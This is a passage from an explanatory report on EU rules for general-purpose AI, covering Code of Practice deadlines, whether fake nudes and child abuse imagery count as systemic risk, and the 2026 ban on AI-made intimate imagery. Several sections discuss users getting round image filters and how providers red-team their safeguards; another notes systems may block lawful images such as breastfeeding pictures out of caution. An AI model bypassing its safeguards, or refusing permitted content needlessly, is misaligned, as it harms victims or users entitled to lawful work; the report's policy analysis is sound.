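| 1 September 2027 | Given the AI Office access to the report, by the time of release |
| 22 September 2027 | Sent the full report, if the AI Office has allowed the longest possible delay |
| 1 March 2028 | Sent an updated report, if this is one of its most capable models and no exception applies |

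The company must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before releasing the model. The second deadline matters mainly when the company notifies the Commission late or releases the model very soon afterwards.

The full report may follow up to 15 business days after release, but only if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. The company must also send an interim report without delay, with its reasons for going ahead and any important changes in the wider risks. It must still assess the risks and decide that they are acceptable before release.

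The Code doesn't require the AI Office to approve the model, and it sets no waiting period before release. The Office may therefore first see the detailed test results on launch day, or even three weeks later. If it finds the assessment poor, people will probably already be using the model. The Commission encourages informal contact during training, which could reveal problems earlier.

Some of the work can only happen after release. The company has to monitor how people use the model and give independent researchers free access to study it. It must also report serious incidents within a fixed number of days after learning that the model was involved. It has two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, including mental health. The 15-day deadline could apply if a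 pupil becomes seriously ill after classmates share a fake nude.

### When a model changes

The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the main training run begins as part of the same model's lifecycle. A new version therefore doesn't restart the process, but it can still require a new assessment.

Under the Code, the company must update its report when it has good reason to think its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. One example is a material change in the model's abilities or the tools it can use. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a full assessment and the updated report before it offers the new version to customers. It then has five business days to send the update to the AI Office. When the reason comes from outside, such as an incident with a similar model, the company only has to update the report within a reasonable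 time.

A company that adds a photo-editing button to a chatbot must do the full assessment before the button goes live if the chatbot's model has systemic risk and the button seriously undermines the earlier case for accepting that risk. The Code doesn't require this if the button only creates risks that are not systemic.

For its most capable models, the company must also send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model for every risk it has identified. To use the last exemption, the company must show, among other things, that the model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from small differences that don't materially increase the risk.

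The choice of reference model is a weak point. The company can use a model released before the Code, even if that model has never been through the full assessment. The company must know the older model well and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable, but it may lack such a reason simply because it never looked for problems.

### What signing the Code changes

Signing the Code is voluntary, but every provider of a model with systemic risk must comply with Article 55. Signing is a simpler way to demonstrate compliance. For signatories, the European Commission focuses on checking whether they follow the Code, and it may consider their commitments when setting a fine.

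A company that signs the Code can still be found in breach of the Act, because following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to Samwald and colleagues. Following a harmonised standard would offer more protection because it creates a presumption of compliance. The Code is a temporary tool until such standards exist.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* said that, for the first year, the AI Office would treat signatories who had not yet implemented all their commitments as acting in good faith. That period ended on 2 August 2026.

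A company that doesn't sign the Code has to show that it complies with the Act in some other adequate way. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the company's own measures with those in the Code, so the Code will probably influence even companies that reject it. Such companies may also face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work.

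Providers can also sign individual chapters, but they lose the benefits for any chapter they leave out. xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the safety and security chapter, while Meta had signed nothing as of January 2026, according to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. If Meta releases a model with systemic risk in the EU, Article 55 still requires it to do the assessment and convince the Commission that its own method is good enough.

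## Does harmful imagery count as a systemic risk?

Article 55 requires the provider of a model above the 10^25 threshold to assess and mitigate only systemic risks. The provider therefore has to address fake nudes and child sexual abuse material (CSAM) before release only if they count as systemic risks, however many such images the model could produce. The Act doesn't say whether they do, and some of the politicians who negotiated it disagree with the experts who wrote the Code of Practice.

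### The three conditions

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk in one long sentence with three conditions:

- The risk is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market. This can be due to the models' reach, or to actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
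- It can spread at scale across the "value chain", which runs from the model to the products that companies build with it.

Sexual images easily meet the condition about spreading. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes the "horizontal" spread of content among users from the "vertical" spread of a model's faults into other products. The AI Act is about vertical spread. If a model can undress people in photographs, 50 photo apps built on it can all do the same unless someone blocks it. A fake nude that goes round a school in an afternoon spreads horizontally, so it is not quite what the definition describes.

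The market condition is harder to apply. Under the definition, harm to fundamental rights can cause the market impact but doesn't replace it. If a woman's colleagues pass round a fake nude of her, they seriously violate her dignity and privacy, yet this may have no noticeable effect on any market. Hacker and colleagues reject a purely economic reading as outdated. They argue that the EU market is a legal construction that includes fundamental rights, though they admit that the wording isn't conclusive. A system can also meet the condition through its reach, since a chatbot with tens of millions of European users surely affects the market.

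Most of the dispute is about the word "specific".

### What "specific" could mean

Hacker and colleagues describe three possible readings, which can be called exclusive, comparative and inclusive.

The exclusive reading is very unlikely to be right. It counts a type of risk as systemic only if less advanced models don't pose it at all. That would exclude sexual images, because small image models also make them, but it would also exclude cyberattacks, which older models can help with and which the Code requires every signatory to assess.

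On the comparative reading, a risk counts as systemic if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models. This fits the Act's definition of risk as a combination of probability and severity. For example, the risk of poisoning would count if a newer model gave a would-be poisoner much more help than an older one. If both gave about the same help, the risk wouldn't be systemic, even if it were high.

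On the inclusive reading, a capability counts as high-impact if the most advanced models have it, even if other models have it too, so generating images would be enough. Hacker and colleagues would like a more open definition but conclude that the comparative reading prevails. The Act links high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and training computation, which makes little sense if ordinary image generation qualifies. The Commission's guidelines also treat these capabilities as specific to the most advanced models.

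Under the comparative reading, whether harmful imagery counts as a systemic risk depends on what is compared. Suppose an old, free image model produces a convincing fake nude in 80 of 100 attempts, and a new flagship model without its filters does so in 90. Measured by success rate, the flagship adds little risk. But if only one person in 10,000 would take the trouble to install the old model, while one in 500 would type the request into a chatbot running the flagship, the flagship multiplies the number of potential offenders by 20.

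The definition requires the risk to be specific to capabilities, but it is hard to tell how much of that increase comes from the model's capabilities and how much from its having millions of users. The capabilities include understanding a plain request and keeping a face recognisable while changing the rest of the picture.

Hacker and colleagues accept a similar argument about discrimination. The evidence on whether larger models are more biased is mixed, but they still count large-scale discrimination as systemic, partly because people use the most advanced models more widely. The same reasoning would support including fake nudes. However, they cite "nudification" by less advanced image models as evidence that severe harm doesn't require a frontier model. They want legislators to drop the link between systemic risk and the most advanced models, but until that happens, this evidence supports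 the case for excluding images.

The case may be stronger for video. The Internet Watch Foundation recorded a steep rise in AI-made abuse videos in 2025, which suggests that better models increase the risk, though the count alone can't show whether offenders used frontier models or small ones.

The comparison also changes as small models improve. Once they can make convincing abuse videos, a flagship model that can do so adds less to the risk. The risk could therefore stop counting as systemic when it becomes common.

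### Recital 110

Recitals explain the purpose of an EU law but don't create duties. Recital 110 gives examples of systemic risks, including major accidents, harm to democratic processes and "the dissemination of illegal, false, or discriminatory content". CSAM is illegal, and a fabricated nude of a real person is false and may also be illegal. Taken alone, the recital seems to cover both.

Supporters of inclusion also point to its origin. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris write in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (2025) that the legislators took it almost entirely from the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, a set of international commitments for advanced AI. Caroli helped write the AI Act as a European Parliament staffer. The Hiroshima Code covers harmful bias, breaches of privacy law and threats to human rights, so the legislators probably had more in mind than weapons and runaway AI.

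But a recital can't remove a condition from the definition. Recital 110 also describes systemic risks as increasing with model capabilities, which Hacker and colleagues see as support for the comparative reading.

### What the Code says about sexual images

Appendix 1 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists the four risks that every signatory must assess, and sexual images are not among them. Political deepfakes may be covered, because one of the four, harmful manipulation, includes deceiving large populations. A signatory therefore has a clearer duty to consider fabricated photographs of a candidate taking a bribe than to consider fake nudes of the same candidate.

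Sexual images can enter the assessment only through the list of other possible risks that each signatory compiles. Signatories "will draw upon" examples in the appendix to compile this list. One example covers unlawful, extremist, misleading and other kinds of content, and explicitly includes "risks from child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate images (NCII)".

A signatory must therefore consider these images but doesn't have to conclude that they are a systemic risk. It decides by looking at the nature and sources of the risk. Three characteristics are essential and repeat the conditions in Article 3(65). Six more are "contributing": the risk grows with the model's capabilities, grows with its reach, materialises quickly, sets off other risks, is hard to reverse, or lets a few people do disproportionate harm.

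Fake nudes have most of the contributing characteristics. A user can make one in seconds, one pupil can target a whole class, and victims can rarely get every copy deleted. But a systemic risk must also have every essential characteristic, so the company still has to decide whether the risk is specific to advanced capabilities.

Several rules limit a company's freedom to decide which risks count as systemic. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces a recital under which signatories who are in doubt interpret Appendix 1 in good faith, considering the definition of systemic risk and the probability and severity of harm. They must also take account of serious incidents, experience with similar models and relevant information from the AI Office. After a widely reported wave of fake nudes from a competitor's chatbot, a company would find it hard to justify leaving such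 images out. It must record its key decisions and be able to show them to the AI Office on request.

### How the drafts changed

The first draft, from November 2024, listed six systemic risks, according to DLA Piper (2024): cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control, manipulation, automated AI research and large-scale discrimination. The draft left open how to treat AI-made CSAM and non-consensual intimate images. The digital rights group CDT (2024) objected that the list favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over existing harm to fundamental rights.

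The third draft, from March 2025, named both kinds of images but made assessing them optional. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues report that the draft changed a second group of risks from "additional" to "optional". It also moved discrimination from the compulsory list to this group, leaving the four risks that are compulsory today.

Politicians who had negotiated the AI Act protested in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. One of them, the MEP Kim van Sparrentak, criticised the draft's "complex maze of additional narrowing criteria", as DutchNews' *MEPs warn Brussels on watering down AI risk regulations* (2025) reports. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, told Fortune (2025) that the political climate might have contributed to the change.

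Sexual images were a central concern of a separate letter, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), whose signatories included the children's rights group 5Rights Foundation and the Ada Lovelace Institute. They warned that companies would choose which risks to investigate and outside evaluators would examine only those. A company that did not include fake nudes among its chosen risks could pass an independent evaluation without anyone testing for them.

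Industry wanted a narrower Code, though its objections weren't mainly about sexual images. According to Euronews (2025), the lobby groups CCIA and DOT Europe objected to the rules on external risk assessment. On 8 April 2025, Microsoft's German subsidiary sent Germany's economics ministry a paper titled *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (Lobbyregister, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)*, 2026). In it, Microsoft asked the drafters to include only risks that a provider can assess at the level of the model and to take harmful manipulation off the compulsory list.

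The final Code of July 2025 dropped the "optional" label and instructed signatories to draw on the examples, but kept the four compulsory risks. Hacker and colleagues call this a compromise and doubt that providers and the AI Office will pay much attention to other risks.

In a statement accompanying the final text, the chairs who led the drafting of the chapter asked the Commission to interpret the duties as "only applying to risks that are specific to the frontier of capabilities". They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. If the Commission took this advice, a company could more easily exclude fake nudes from its risk assessment when small models make them equally well.

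### The arguments for and against inclusion

The strongest argument against counting harmful imagery as a systemic risk is that small models do the same damage. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) replies that a model above the Act's thresholds is already likely to have a greater impact, so the Code shouldn't add a second test for each risk. The civil society letter adds that the Act also covers models whose impact is equivalent to that of models with high-impact capabilities. If the Commission designates a model because of its reach, it would be odd to let the provider ignore the harms that reach causes.

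This is a good argument about the Act's purpose, but it gives almost no effect to the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities", which a court would probably hesitate to ignore. The comparative reading gives those words effect and still allows sexual images to count as a systemic risk when an advanced model makes the problem significantly worse.

Opponents also argue that these harms arise in finished products, where filters and user accounts matter more than the model. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues reply with the example of LAION-5B, a public dataset for training image models. Researchers were able to find CSAM in it only because it was open. With a private dataset, often only the model's developer can find and remove such material. Even Microsoft's paper gives CSAM as an example of training data that a provider can more clearly identify as unsuitable at the model level. These points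 are a strong reason to give model developers some responsibility, but they don't show that the risk is specific to the most advanced models.

A related objection is that other rules already deal with the problem. Microsoft made this argument about manipulation, which the Act's prohibitions partly cover, and since December 2026 a company could say the same about sexual images. The signatories of the civil society letter argue that providers must assess systemic risks even when other companies have duties to address the same harm. The ban also applies to systems rather than models, so it doesn't require a developer to examine a model before other companies build on it.

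### What each reading means for a provider

Consider a company that has signed the Code and whose flagship model, trained with more than 10^25 operations, draws pictures itself. Its work on sexual images depends on how it reads "specific":

| Reading | What the company does about fake nudes and CSAM |
|---|---|
| Exclusive | Considers them, notes that small models also make them, and goes no further |
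| Comparative | Measures how much the flagship adds to the risk, and does a full analysis if the increase is significant |
| Inclusive | Does a full analysis if the other conditions are met, without comparing the flagship with weaker models |

The comparative reading requires a baseline. For fake nudes, the company could give the flagship and several free models the same requests, using photographs of consenting adults, and compare the success rates, the realism and the skill needed to use each model. If it then identifies a systemic risk outside the Code's fixed four, and capability tiers don't suit that risk, the Code allows it to judge whether the risk is acceptable by another measure, such as a maximum share of attempts that succeed.

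A company that hasn't signed the Code doesn't have to work through Appendix 1, but the same definition applies to it.

Even if a signatory decides that the images aren't a systemic risk, its model report must include the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) and the topics the model should refuse. The AI Office could therefore see whether the company tells the model to refuse requests to undress people, but not how often the model complies with such requests.

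The provider of a small image model has no systemic-risk duties under any reading unless the Commission designates the model, which it can do only for general-purpose models. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, describe this gap for a protein-design model that could help develop biological weapons. A model that can only undress people in images would probably fall into the same gap.

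Now suppose the flagship only produces text. When a user asks the chatbot to change a photograph, the flagship writes detailed instructions that a separate, much smaller image model follows. The company can't dismiss the risk just because the flagship doesn't generate images itself, since its assessment has to take such connected software into account. Appendix 1 also lists access to other AI models as a possible source of systemic risk.

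On the comparative reading, the company would have to measure what the language model contributes. Suppose testers get 20 fake nudes from 1,000 attempts when they write the instructions themselves, and 150 when the flagship writes them, which raises the success rate from 2% to 15%. The company should then repeat the test with a weaker language model. If the weaker model also produces about 150, the increase isn't specific to advanced capabilities. If it produces only 30, there is a good case for treating the risk as systemic.

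On the inclusive reading, the flagship's ability to write the instructions could be enough to require a full analysis of how the two models work together. On the exclusive reading, neither model would need that analysis, because small language models can also write such instructions and the image model is below the threshold.

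## What does the ban on AI-made intimate and child abuse imagery require?

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) places the ban on sexual imagery in Article 5, the AI Act's list of prohibited practices. Point (ba) covers non-consensual intimate material and point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The ban has no compute threshold, so it applies to a photo app with a thousand users as well as to a chatbot built on a flagship model. A provider also can't avoid the ban on the grounds that smaller models make the same pictures.

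These two points forbid anyone to place on the market, put into service or use an AI system that generates or manipulates such material. On their own, they would cover almost any capable image generator, because a determined user can get such material from it. Paragraph 1a therefore limits the ban to two situations for providers and one for deployers. Most of the hard questions concern companies that never meant their product to make sexual images but did too little to prevent it.

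### How the ban came about

The Commission's original proposal for the Digital Omnibus on AI, from November 2025, did not include the ban, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. In early 2026, users of the chatbot Grok made large numbers of sexual deepfakes, some of them of children. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, traces the ban to an initiative by members of the European Parliament (MEPs), 57 of them according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026).

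Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* credits Michael McNamara, one of the two MEPs who led Parliament's work on the amendments. Cuatrecasas says the Council, which represents the member states' governments, was the first to introduce the ban. Both accounts can be right, because centre-right and centre-left MEPs agreed on a ban on 11 March, but the Council was the first to adopt a formal position, on 13 March, as Slaughter and May's *AI Omnibus update* (2026) notes. The full Parliament followed on 26 March, by 569 votes to 45 with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

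According to Cuatrecasas, the Council's text focused on "nudifier apps" and AI-generated CSAM, while Parliament's focused on intimate content made without consent. A ban on nudifier apps alone would miss general chatbots, and a ban that depends on consent doesn't suit pictures of invented children, because there is no real person to give consent. The final text covers both kinds of material and describes the provider's responsibility in more detail than either earlier text did.

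In April, between the two positions and the compromise, the human rights organisation AlgorithmWatch supported the ban but asked for a precise definition of consent, an exclusion for depictions of people who don't exist, and liability only for companies without adequate safeguards (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026, *Addition to the AI Act*). The final text includes all three, but not AlgorithmWatch's broader proposal that apps should need consent for any edited depiction of a real person, apart from art and satire.

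Negotiators reached the compromise on 6 May, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Parliament adopted it on 16 June without further amendments, according to a second Council note.

### Which material the ban covers

Point (ba) covers only material that shows sexually explicit activity or a person's intimate parts. Recital 12 lists intimate parts as the genitals, the pubic area, the anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae.

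An image counts as "realistic" if the person in it looks believable, even in an impossible scene, such as a nude of a colleague standing on the moon. The body doesn't have to match the colleague's real one, so a company can't argue that a fake nude is harmless because the body is inaccurate. The ban doesn't cover cartoonish or physically impossible bodies.

Neither Article 5 nor recitals 10 to 16 define "identifiable". EU data protection law uses the same word for people whom others can recognise directly or indirectly, and a court might well adopt that meaning. A person whose face isn't in the picture could then count as identifiable if a tattoo reveals who they are.

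Consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit. An employee whose manager pressures her into agreeing hasn't consented freely. Someone who agrees to one nude portrait hasn't specifically agreed to a sex video. Recital 12 allows for cases where doctors need such images to diagnose or treat a patient who cannot consent, for instance in an emergency.

Paragraph 1b excludes edits that neither increase the exposure of intimate parts nor change the nature of a sexual activity. Software that brightens an existing nude photograph or adds a caption therefore hasn't "manipulated" it under the ban, even if the person in the photograph objects. The exclusion makes sense for a law about what AI adds to an image, but it means the ban does little against people who share real nude photographs.

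Point (bb) covers "performances" as well as recorded material. The EU's criminal-law directive on child sexual abuse defines these as live shows, so the ban could apply to a system that alters a video stream while people watch.

| What the AI system makes, without anyone's consent | Does the material fall under the ban? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague's holiday photograph, altered to show her naked | Yes | Realistic, and people can identify her |
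| The same photograph, altered to show her in ordinary underwear | No | It reveals no intimate parts |
| A crude cartoon of a naked politician | No | Not realistic |
| A photorealistic nude of an invented adult | No | Nobody is identifiable |
| A photorealistic sexual image of an invented child | Yes | CSAM doesn't need an identifiable victim |
| A real topless photograph with a new background | No | The exposure is the same |
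| The same topless photograph, altered to show full nudity | Yes | The exposure is greater |

Point (bb) has one exception, for cases where a "without right" defence applies under national law. Under the criminal-law directive, certain acts are punishable only if a person commits them "without right", so countries can protect people who have a legitimate reason. Recital 13 gives the examples of authorities generating or altering such material to investigate crimes or conduct criminal proceedings, and of testers using an AI system to check whether it complies with the ban.

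The testing example matters to providers because trying to make a system produce CSAM could otherwise be a crime. But the exception depends on national law, and a recital can't create a defence that a country doesn't have. A company with testers in Dublin and Berlin therefore has to check both Irish and German law before testing starts.

### When a provider breaches the ban

In the simpler situation, the system's intended purpose is to make the prohibited material. As with high-risk systems, the intended purpose depends on how the provider presents the product. Safeguards can't make such a system lawful, so an app sold for digitally undressing strangers is banned even if it blocks photographs of celebrities.

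Other systems fall under the ban if three conditions all apply:

- The system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functions make the material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome.
- Users can get this outcome without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent the material and to correct misuse that the provider observes or others report.

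"Reasonably foreseeable" is an objective test based on what a sensible provider would have expected, so a company isn't excused by failing to consider the problem. Fake nudes made with a photo editor clearly meet this test.

The Article doesn't define "reproducible", but the word presumably excludes one-off results. If an image editor returns one unexplained nude in 50,000 ordinary holiday pictures and nobody can make it happen again, that result is probably not reproducible. If a particular phrase produces a nude in six of every ten attempts, the result is clearly reproducible.

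"Significant technical modification" has no definition either. It surely covers retraining a model on thousands of nude photographs but not rewording a request. Deleting one line of code that calls a filter is less clear, because it changes the software but takes only a few seconds. Under Recital 12, safeguards should deal with foreseeable ways around them that don't need a significant modification, which suggests judging a modification by the effort and skill it takes. On that view, deleting the line isn't significant.

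The recital also explains the third condition. Safeguards must be reasonable for the specific system, and they are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the material in each case. The recital's examples include cleaning the training data, filters, abuse detection and a way for people to report images, but none is compulsory.

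A provider needs safeguards both to prevent the material and to correct misuse. A company that launches with excellent filters but ignores reports that users have bypassed them could still breach the ban. Recital 12 suggests that providers who run their system through a website or platform could follow up cases of misuse and report them, within the limits of data protection law.

Recital 12 adds that the ban shouldn't stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate or alter images. A company may therefore keep an unfiltered version of its system in its laboratory, as long as it complies with criminal law on CSAM.

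### When a deployer breaches it

A deployer breaches the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. For example, if an advertising agency edits swimwear photographs with a badly protected image tool and the tool unexpectedly removes a model's bikini, the agency hasn't breached the ban, because recital 12 excludes accidents. The agency may keep using the tool for its ordinary work. The provider is responsible for choosing a safe product.

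If an employee at the agency deliberately makes a fake nude of an actress for a campaign, the agency breaches the ban, whether the tool had no filters or the employee got around good ones. In the second case, the provider might not be in breach.

The rule also affects researchers who test products after release. A university that makes fake nudes of real people to see whether a chatbot's filters work is using the system for the purpose the Act prohibits, and point (ba) has no "without right" exception. Researchers can avoid this by using photographs of adults who have explicitly agreed to the test.

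### Why providers have to test before release

Article 5 doesn't require providers to test or document anything. A provider that releases an untested photo editor complies with the ban if the filters happen to work well, and a year of testing doesn't excuse releasing an editor with poor filters.

But a provider can hardly know which of these it is without testing. It may foresee from the training data and the product's features that users will get nude images, but someone has to try to reproduce the outcome to find out whether it is reproducible. Safeguards need testing too, because a filter that works on plain requests in English may fail on requests in Polish or on a series of small edits, and nobody can tell this from its design alone.

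The ban applies when a provider places the system on the market, so the safeguards must be adequate from the first day. A provider that waits for users to find the gaps has already risked breaking the law. Recital 12 also calls for safeguards that work "demonstrably", so a provider without test results will have little evidence to show an authority that doubts its filters.

This is a strong practical reason to test, but it is not an express legal duty. By contrast, the maker of recruitment software that only sorts applications by language can have an express duty to document an assessment. Recruitment is a listed use, but the maker may rely on the exception for narrow tasks. It must then document before release its assessment that the exception applies, and recital 22 confirms that authorities should be able to request this document. A maker that fails to document the assessment breaches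 the Act even if its conclusion is right.

The maker of the photo editor doesn't have that obligation under Article 5. An authority can't fine the company under the ban just for having no test report, and may have to test the product to show that its safeguards are inadequate. The ban sets no test method, sample size or acceptable failure rate, and doesn't require outside review.

The provider also has less to find out than in a risk assessment under Article 9. It needs to know whether its system makes the banned images and how well its safeguards prevent this. It doesn't have to estimate how badly a fake nude would hurt the victim or weigh that harm against the product's benefits, because legislators have already decided that this material is unacceptable.

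### A dedicated nudification app

Köver describes a typical nudification service, where users sign up with an email address, get the first few pictures free, and upload an ordinary portrait to receive a realistic nude. Nobody asks the person in the portrait for consent. The ban clearly covers this service because its purpose is to make non-consensual intimate material. The provider may not put it on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

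Removing every mention of nudity from its website and renaming the product a "body editor" wouldn't help the company much. It could then argue that nude images aren't the intended purpose, but the system's training and functions would still make them a foreseeable outcome, and it has no safeguards against them. The second way a system can fall under the ban exists partly to cover products like this.

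The company could try to serve only people who want nude pictures of themselves. Recital 12 allows for such products, but they should reliably collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent. A checkbox reading "I have permission" would not do this, because an abuser could tick it. The company would probably need to check that the user is the person in the photograph, for example with a live selfie. It would also have to keep out photographs of children, whose consent is irrelevant under point (bb).

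### A general image editor with filters

The provider of the ordinary photo-editing app doesn't want it to produce nude images of real people, so its compliance with the ban depends on whether it has done enough to prevent them.

Suppose its testers take photographs of 50 consenting adults and try 40 different requests on each, for 2,000 attempts in total. With the filters off, 1,400 attempts (70%) produce a realistic nude. That rate makes the outcome clearly reproducible, so the provider needs adequate safeguards. With the filters on, only six attempts (0.3%) succeed.

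That result is less reassuring if the provider finds that all six came from the same request, which would then work on six of the 50 photographs, or 12%. Someone who has ten photographs of a former partner and tries the request once on each would have about a 72% chance of getting at least one fake nude (1 − 0.88^10), if the attempts are independent. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann note that users discuss new ways round safeguards in online forums, so the provider should expect a request like this to spread. It would be hard to call the filters reliable until they block it.

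Even after the fix, users will probably find workarounds that the testers missed. A new workaround doesn't automatically mean that the provider broke the law at launch, but the provider has to correct the problem once it observes it or someone reports it. The Article sets no deadline for this. For a web app, a delay of several weeks would be difficult to defend, because the provider can change a filter for everyone at once.

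Köver explains that for general generators and chatbots, the prohibition concerns the part of the system that generates the forbidden content. If an image editor can't be made safe enough, the provider could therefore switch off edits to photographs of people and keep the rest of the app.

### Openly released model weights

If the company publishes the weights of its image model (the numbers learned in training) for anyone to download, the open-source exemption doesn't help it. But Article 5 bans only certain AI *systems*, and a file of weights is a model.

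The wording suggests that the ban doesn't cover a model on its own. Article 4a, which the same amending regulation added, refers to "AI systems and models" when it allows companies to use sensitive data to correct bias, but the legislators didn't use that phrase in Article 5. Recital 97 of the original AI Act also explains that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

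The narrower reading seems better, though Recital 12 gives some support for a wider one. It mentions open-source releases when it discusses what a provider must do about misuse, which would be odd if the ban never covered them. But the recital refers to the release strategy of an AI system, so it may mean only open-source packages that include the software needed to run the model. A breach can also lead to very large fines, which favours the narrower reading because companies should be able to tell in advance what is forbidden.

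Developers often publish more than the weights. If they add a program with a text box for typing requests, the package looks like a system and the ban can apply. This gives developers a perverse incentive to leave out the program, along with any filter built into it. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann wanted general-purpose models as well as systems to prevent this material, but the final text doesn't go that far.

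A package that counts as a system must have adequate safeguards at release. If its only safeguard is a separate filter that any user can delete in seconds, the provider will struggle to show that the filter reliably prevents the banned imagery. Removing nude pictures from the training data offers more protection, since users can't undo that by deleting a file.

Recital 12 is more lenient about what happens afterwards. Corrective measures have to be reasonable for the specific system, taking into account how the provider released it. The company can't repair copies that people have already downloaded, but it could still publish a safer version, stop offering the old one and warn the sites that host it.

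Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann argued that someone who removes a model's safeguards should be responsible for the resulting system, and that the original developer should not. Köver reports that the new rules work this way. Article 5 doesn't state this directly, but it follows fairly well from the Act's other terms. Whoever turns the model into a nudification app and offers it under their own name is the provider of that app, and the original developer isn't responsible for outcomes that require a significant technical modification.

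The ban might not cover hobbyists who share an altered model for free, outside any commercial activity, or people who download it and make fake nudes at home.

### The objections to the ban

No filter stops every attempt. Köver notes that OpenAI and Google block requests to show a person naked, but that users can get round these measures. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann therefore objected to making providers liable for every conceivable misuse, and did not want to ban systems whose safeguards take considerable effort to bypass.

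The final text largely reflects this, since it requires "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, but it isn't entirely consistent. Article 5 requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while under recital 12 it is enough if they "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. A filter that stops 99% of attempts greatly reduces the likelihood, but with 100,000 attempts a month it would still let through 1,000 images. It is unclear whether this counts as reliable prevention. If the two provisions conflict, Article 5 prevails.

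The reference to the state of the art makes the standard somewhat more concrete, because a provider can compare its safeguards with those of its competitors. It also raises the standard as filters improve. Matching competitors isn't enough if the whole industry has weak filters, because the recital also requires the measures to work.

Another objection is that the ban restricts freedom of expression. The legislators concede in recital 14 that it interferes with this freedom and with the freedom to run a business. They say the interference is justified because the ban protects other people's rights, including children's, and is narrow. It covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, excludes consensual images, and requires only reasonable safeguards from providers whose systems have other purposes.

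This is a good answer for the prohibited images themselves. Public debate seems to lose nothing when people can't make realistic fake nudes of their neighbours. Satirists lose a little, because point (ba) has no exception for a photorealistic nude of a president, but they can still draw cartoons.

The ban may lead providers to block lawful images as a precaution. A company risks a fine if it lets through a fake nude, but the ban doesn't penalise it for refusing a breastfeeding picture, a life drawing or a medical illustration. Blocking all nudity is also easier than working out whether the person shown is real and has consented. Recital 12 names try-on apps and medical simulations as lawful, which may reassure their makers, but it doesn't require providers of general chatbots to offer anything similar.

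The objection about open source is partly about competition. Köver reports that AlgorithmWatch warned that developers could abandon open models if they were liable for everything strangers did with them, leaving the market to the few large companies that already dominate it. The lenient rule on corrective measures reduces this risk, but it also leaves victims with less protection, because the models that developers can't correct are the ones whose safeguards are easiest to remove.

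### The Commission's guidance

Many of these questions depend on how authorities interpret a few adjectives. The guidance on the ban was still a draft when the ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* invites comments on the draft until 8 January 2027, so providers will have to comply for at least five weeks before the guidance is final.

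The draft supplements the Commission's guidelines on the Act's older prohibitions. Those guidelines date from February 2025, long before legislators added this ban. *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (Pingen, 2025) describes them as non-binding, and courts won't have to follow the new ones either.

### Harmful images outside the ban

The largest group of sexual images outside the ban shows people partly undressed. An image editor that puts a classmate in lingerie without her consent doesn't make prohibited material if her intimate parts stay covered. The border isn't always clear, because a transparent bikini may reveal what it nominally covers, and a very small one may expose the buttocks, which recital 12 lists. To stay safely within the law, a provider would do well to block such edits to photographs of real people, but the Article doesn't require it to block ordinary swimwear.

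The ban does not cover non-sexual humiliation either, such as a realistic picture of a colleague covered in bruises, begging in the street or giving a Nazi salute. It also does not cover violent scenes, extremist propaganda or fabricated evidence of a politician's crimes. Digital Watch's *EDPS and regulators unite to address misuse of AI imagery across jurisdictions* reports that data protection authorities from 61 jurisdictions and the European Data Protection Supervisor took a wider view of the problem, warning about defamatory depictions as well as intimate ones.

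Recital 16 leaves people free to use national remedies that protect their image, privacy and dignity. The colleague shown with fake bruises could sue whoever made the picture, if she can identify them. But for most of these images, Article 5 gives the provider no reason to test before release whether its system will make them.

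## How can a provider test for and prevent such images before release?

Recital 12 suggests safeguards to companies like the maker of the photo-editing app, ranging from cleaning the training data to handling complaints. A few change what the model can produce, while most take effect only once someone is using the app. None works every time, so providers usually combine several.

### Cleaning the training data

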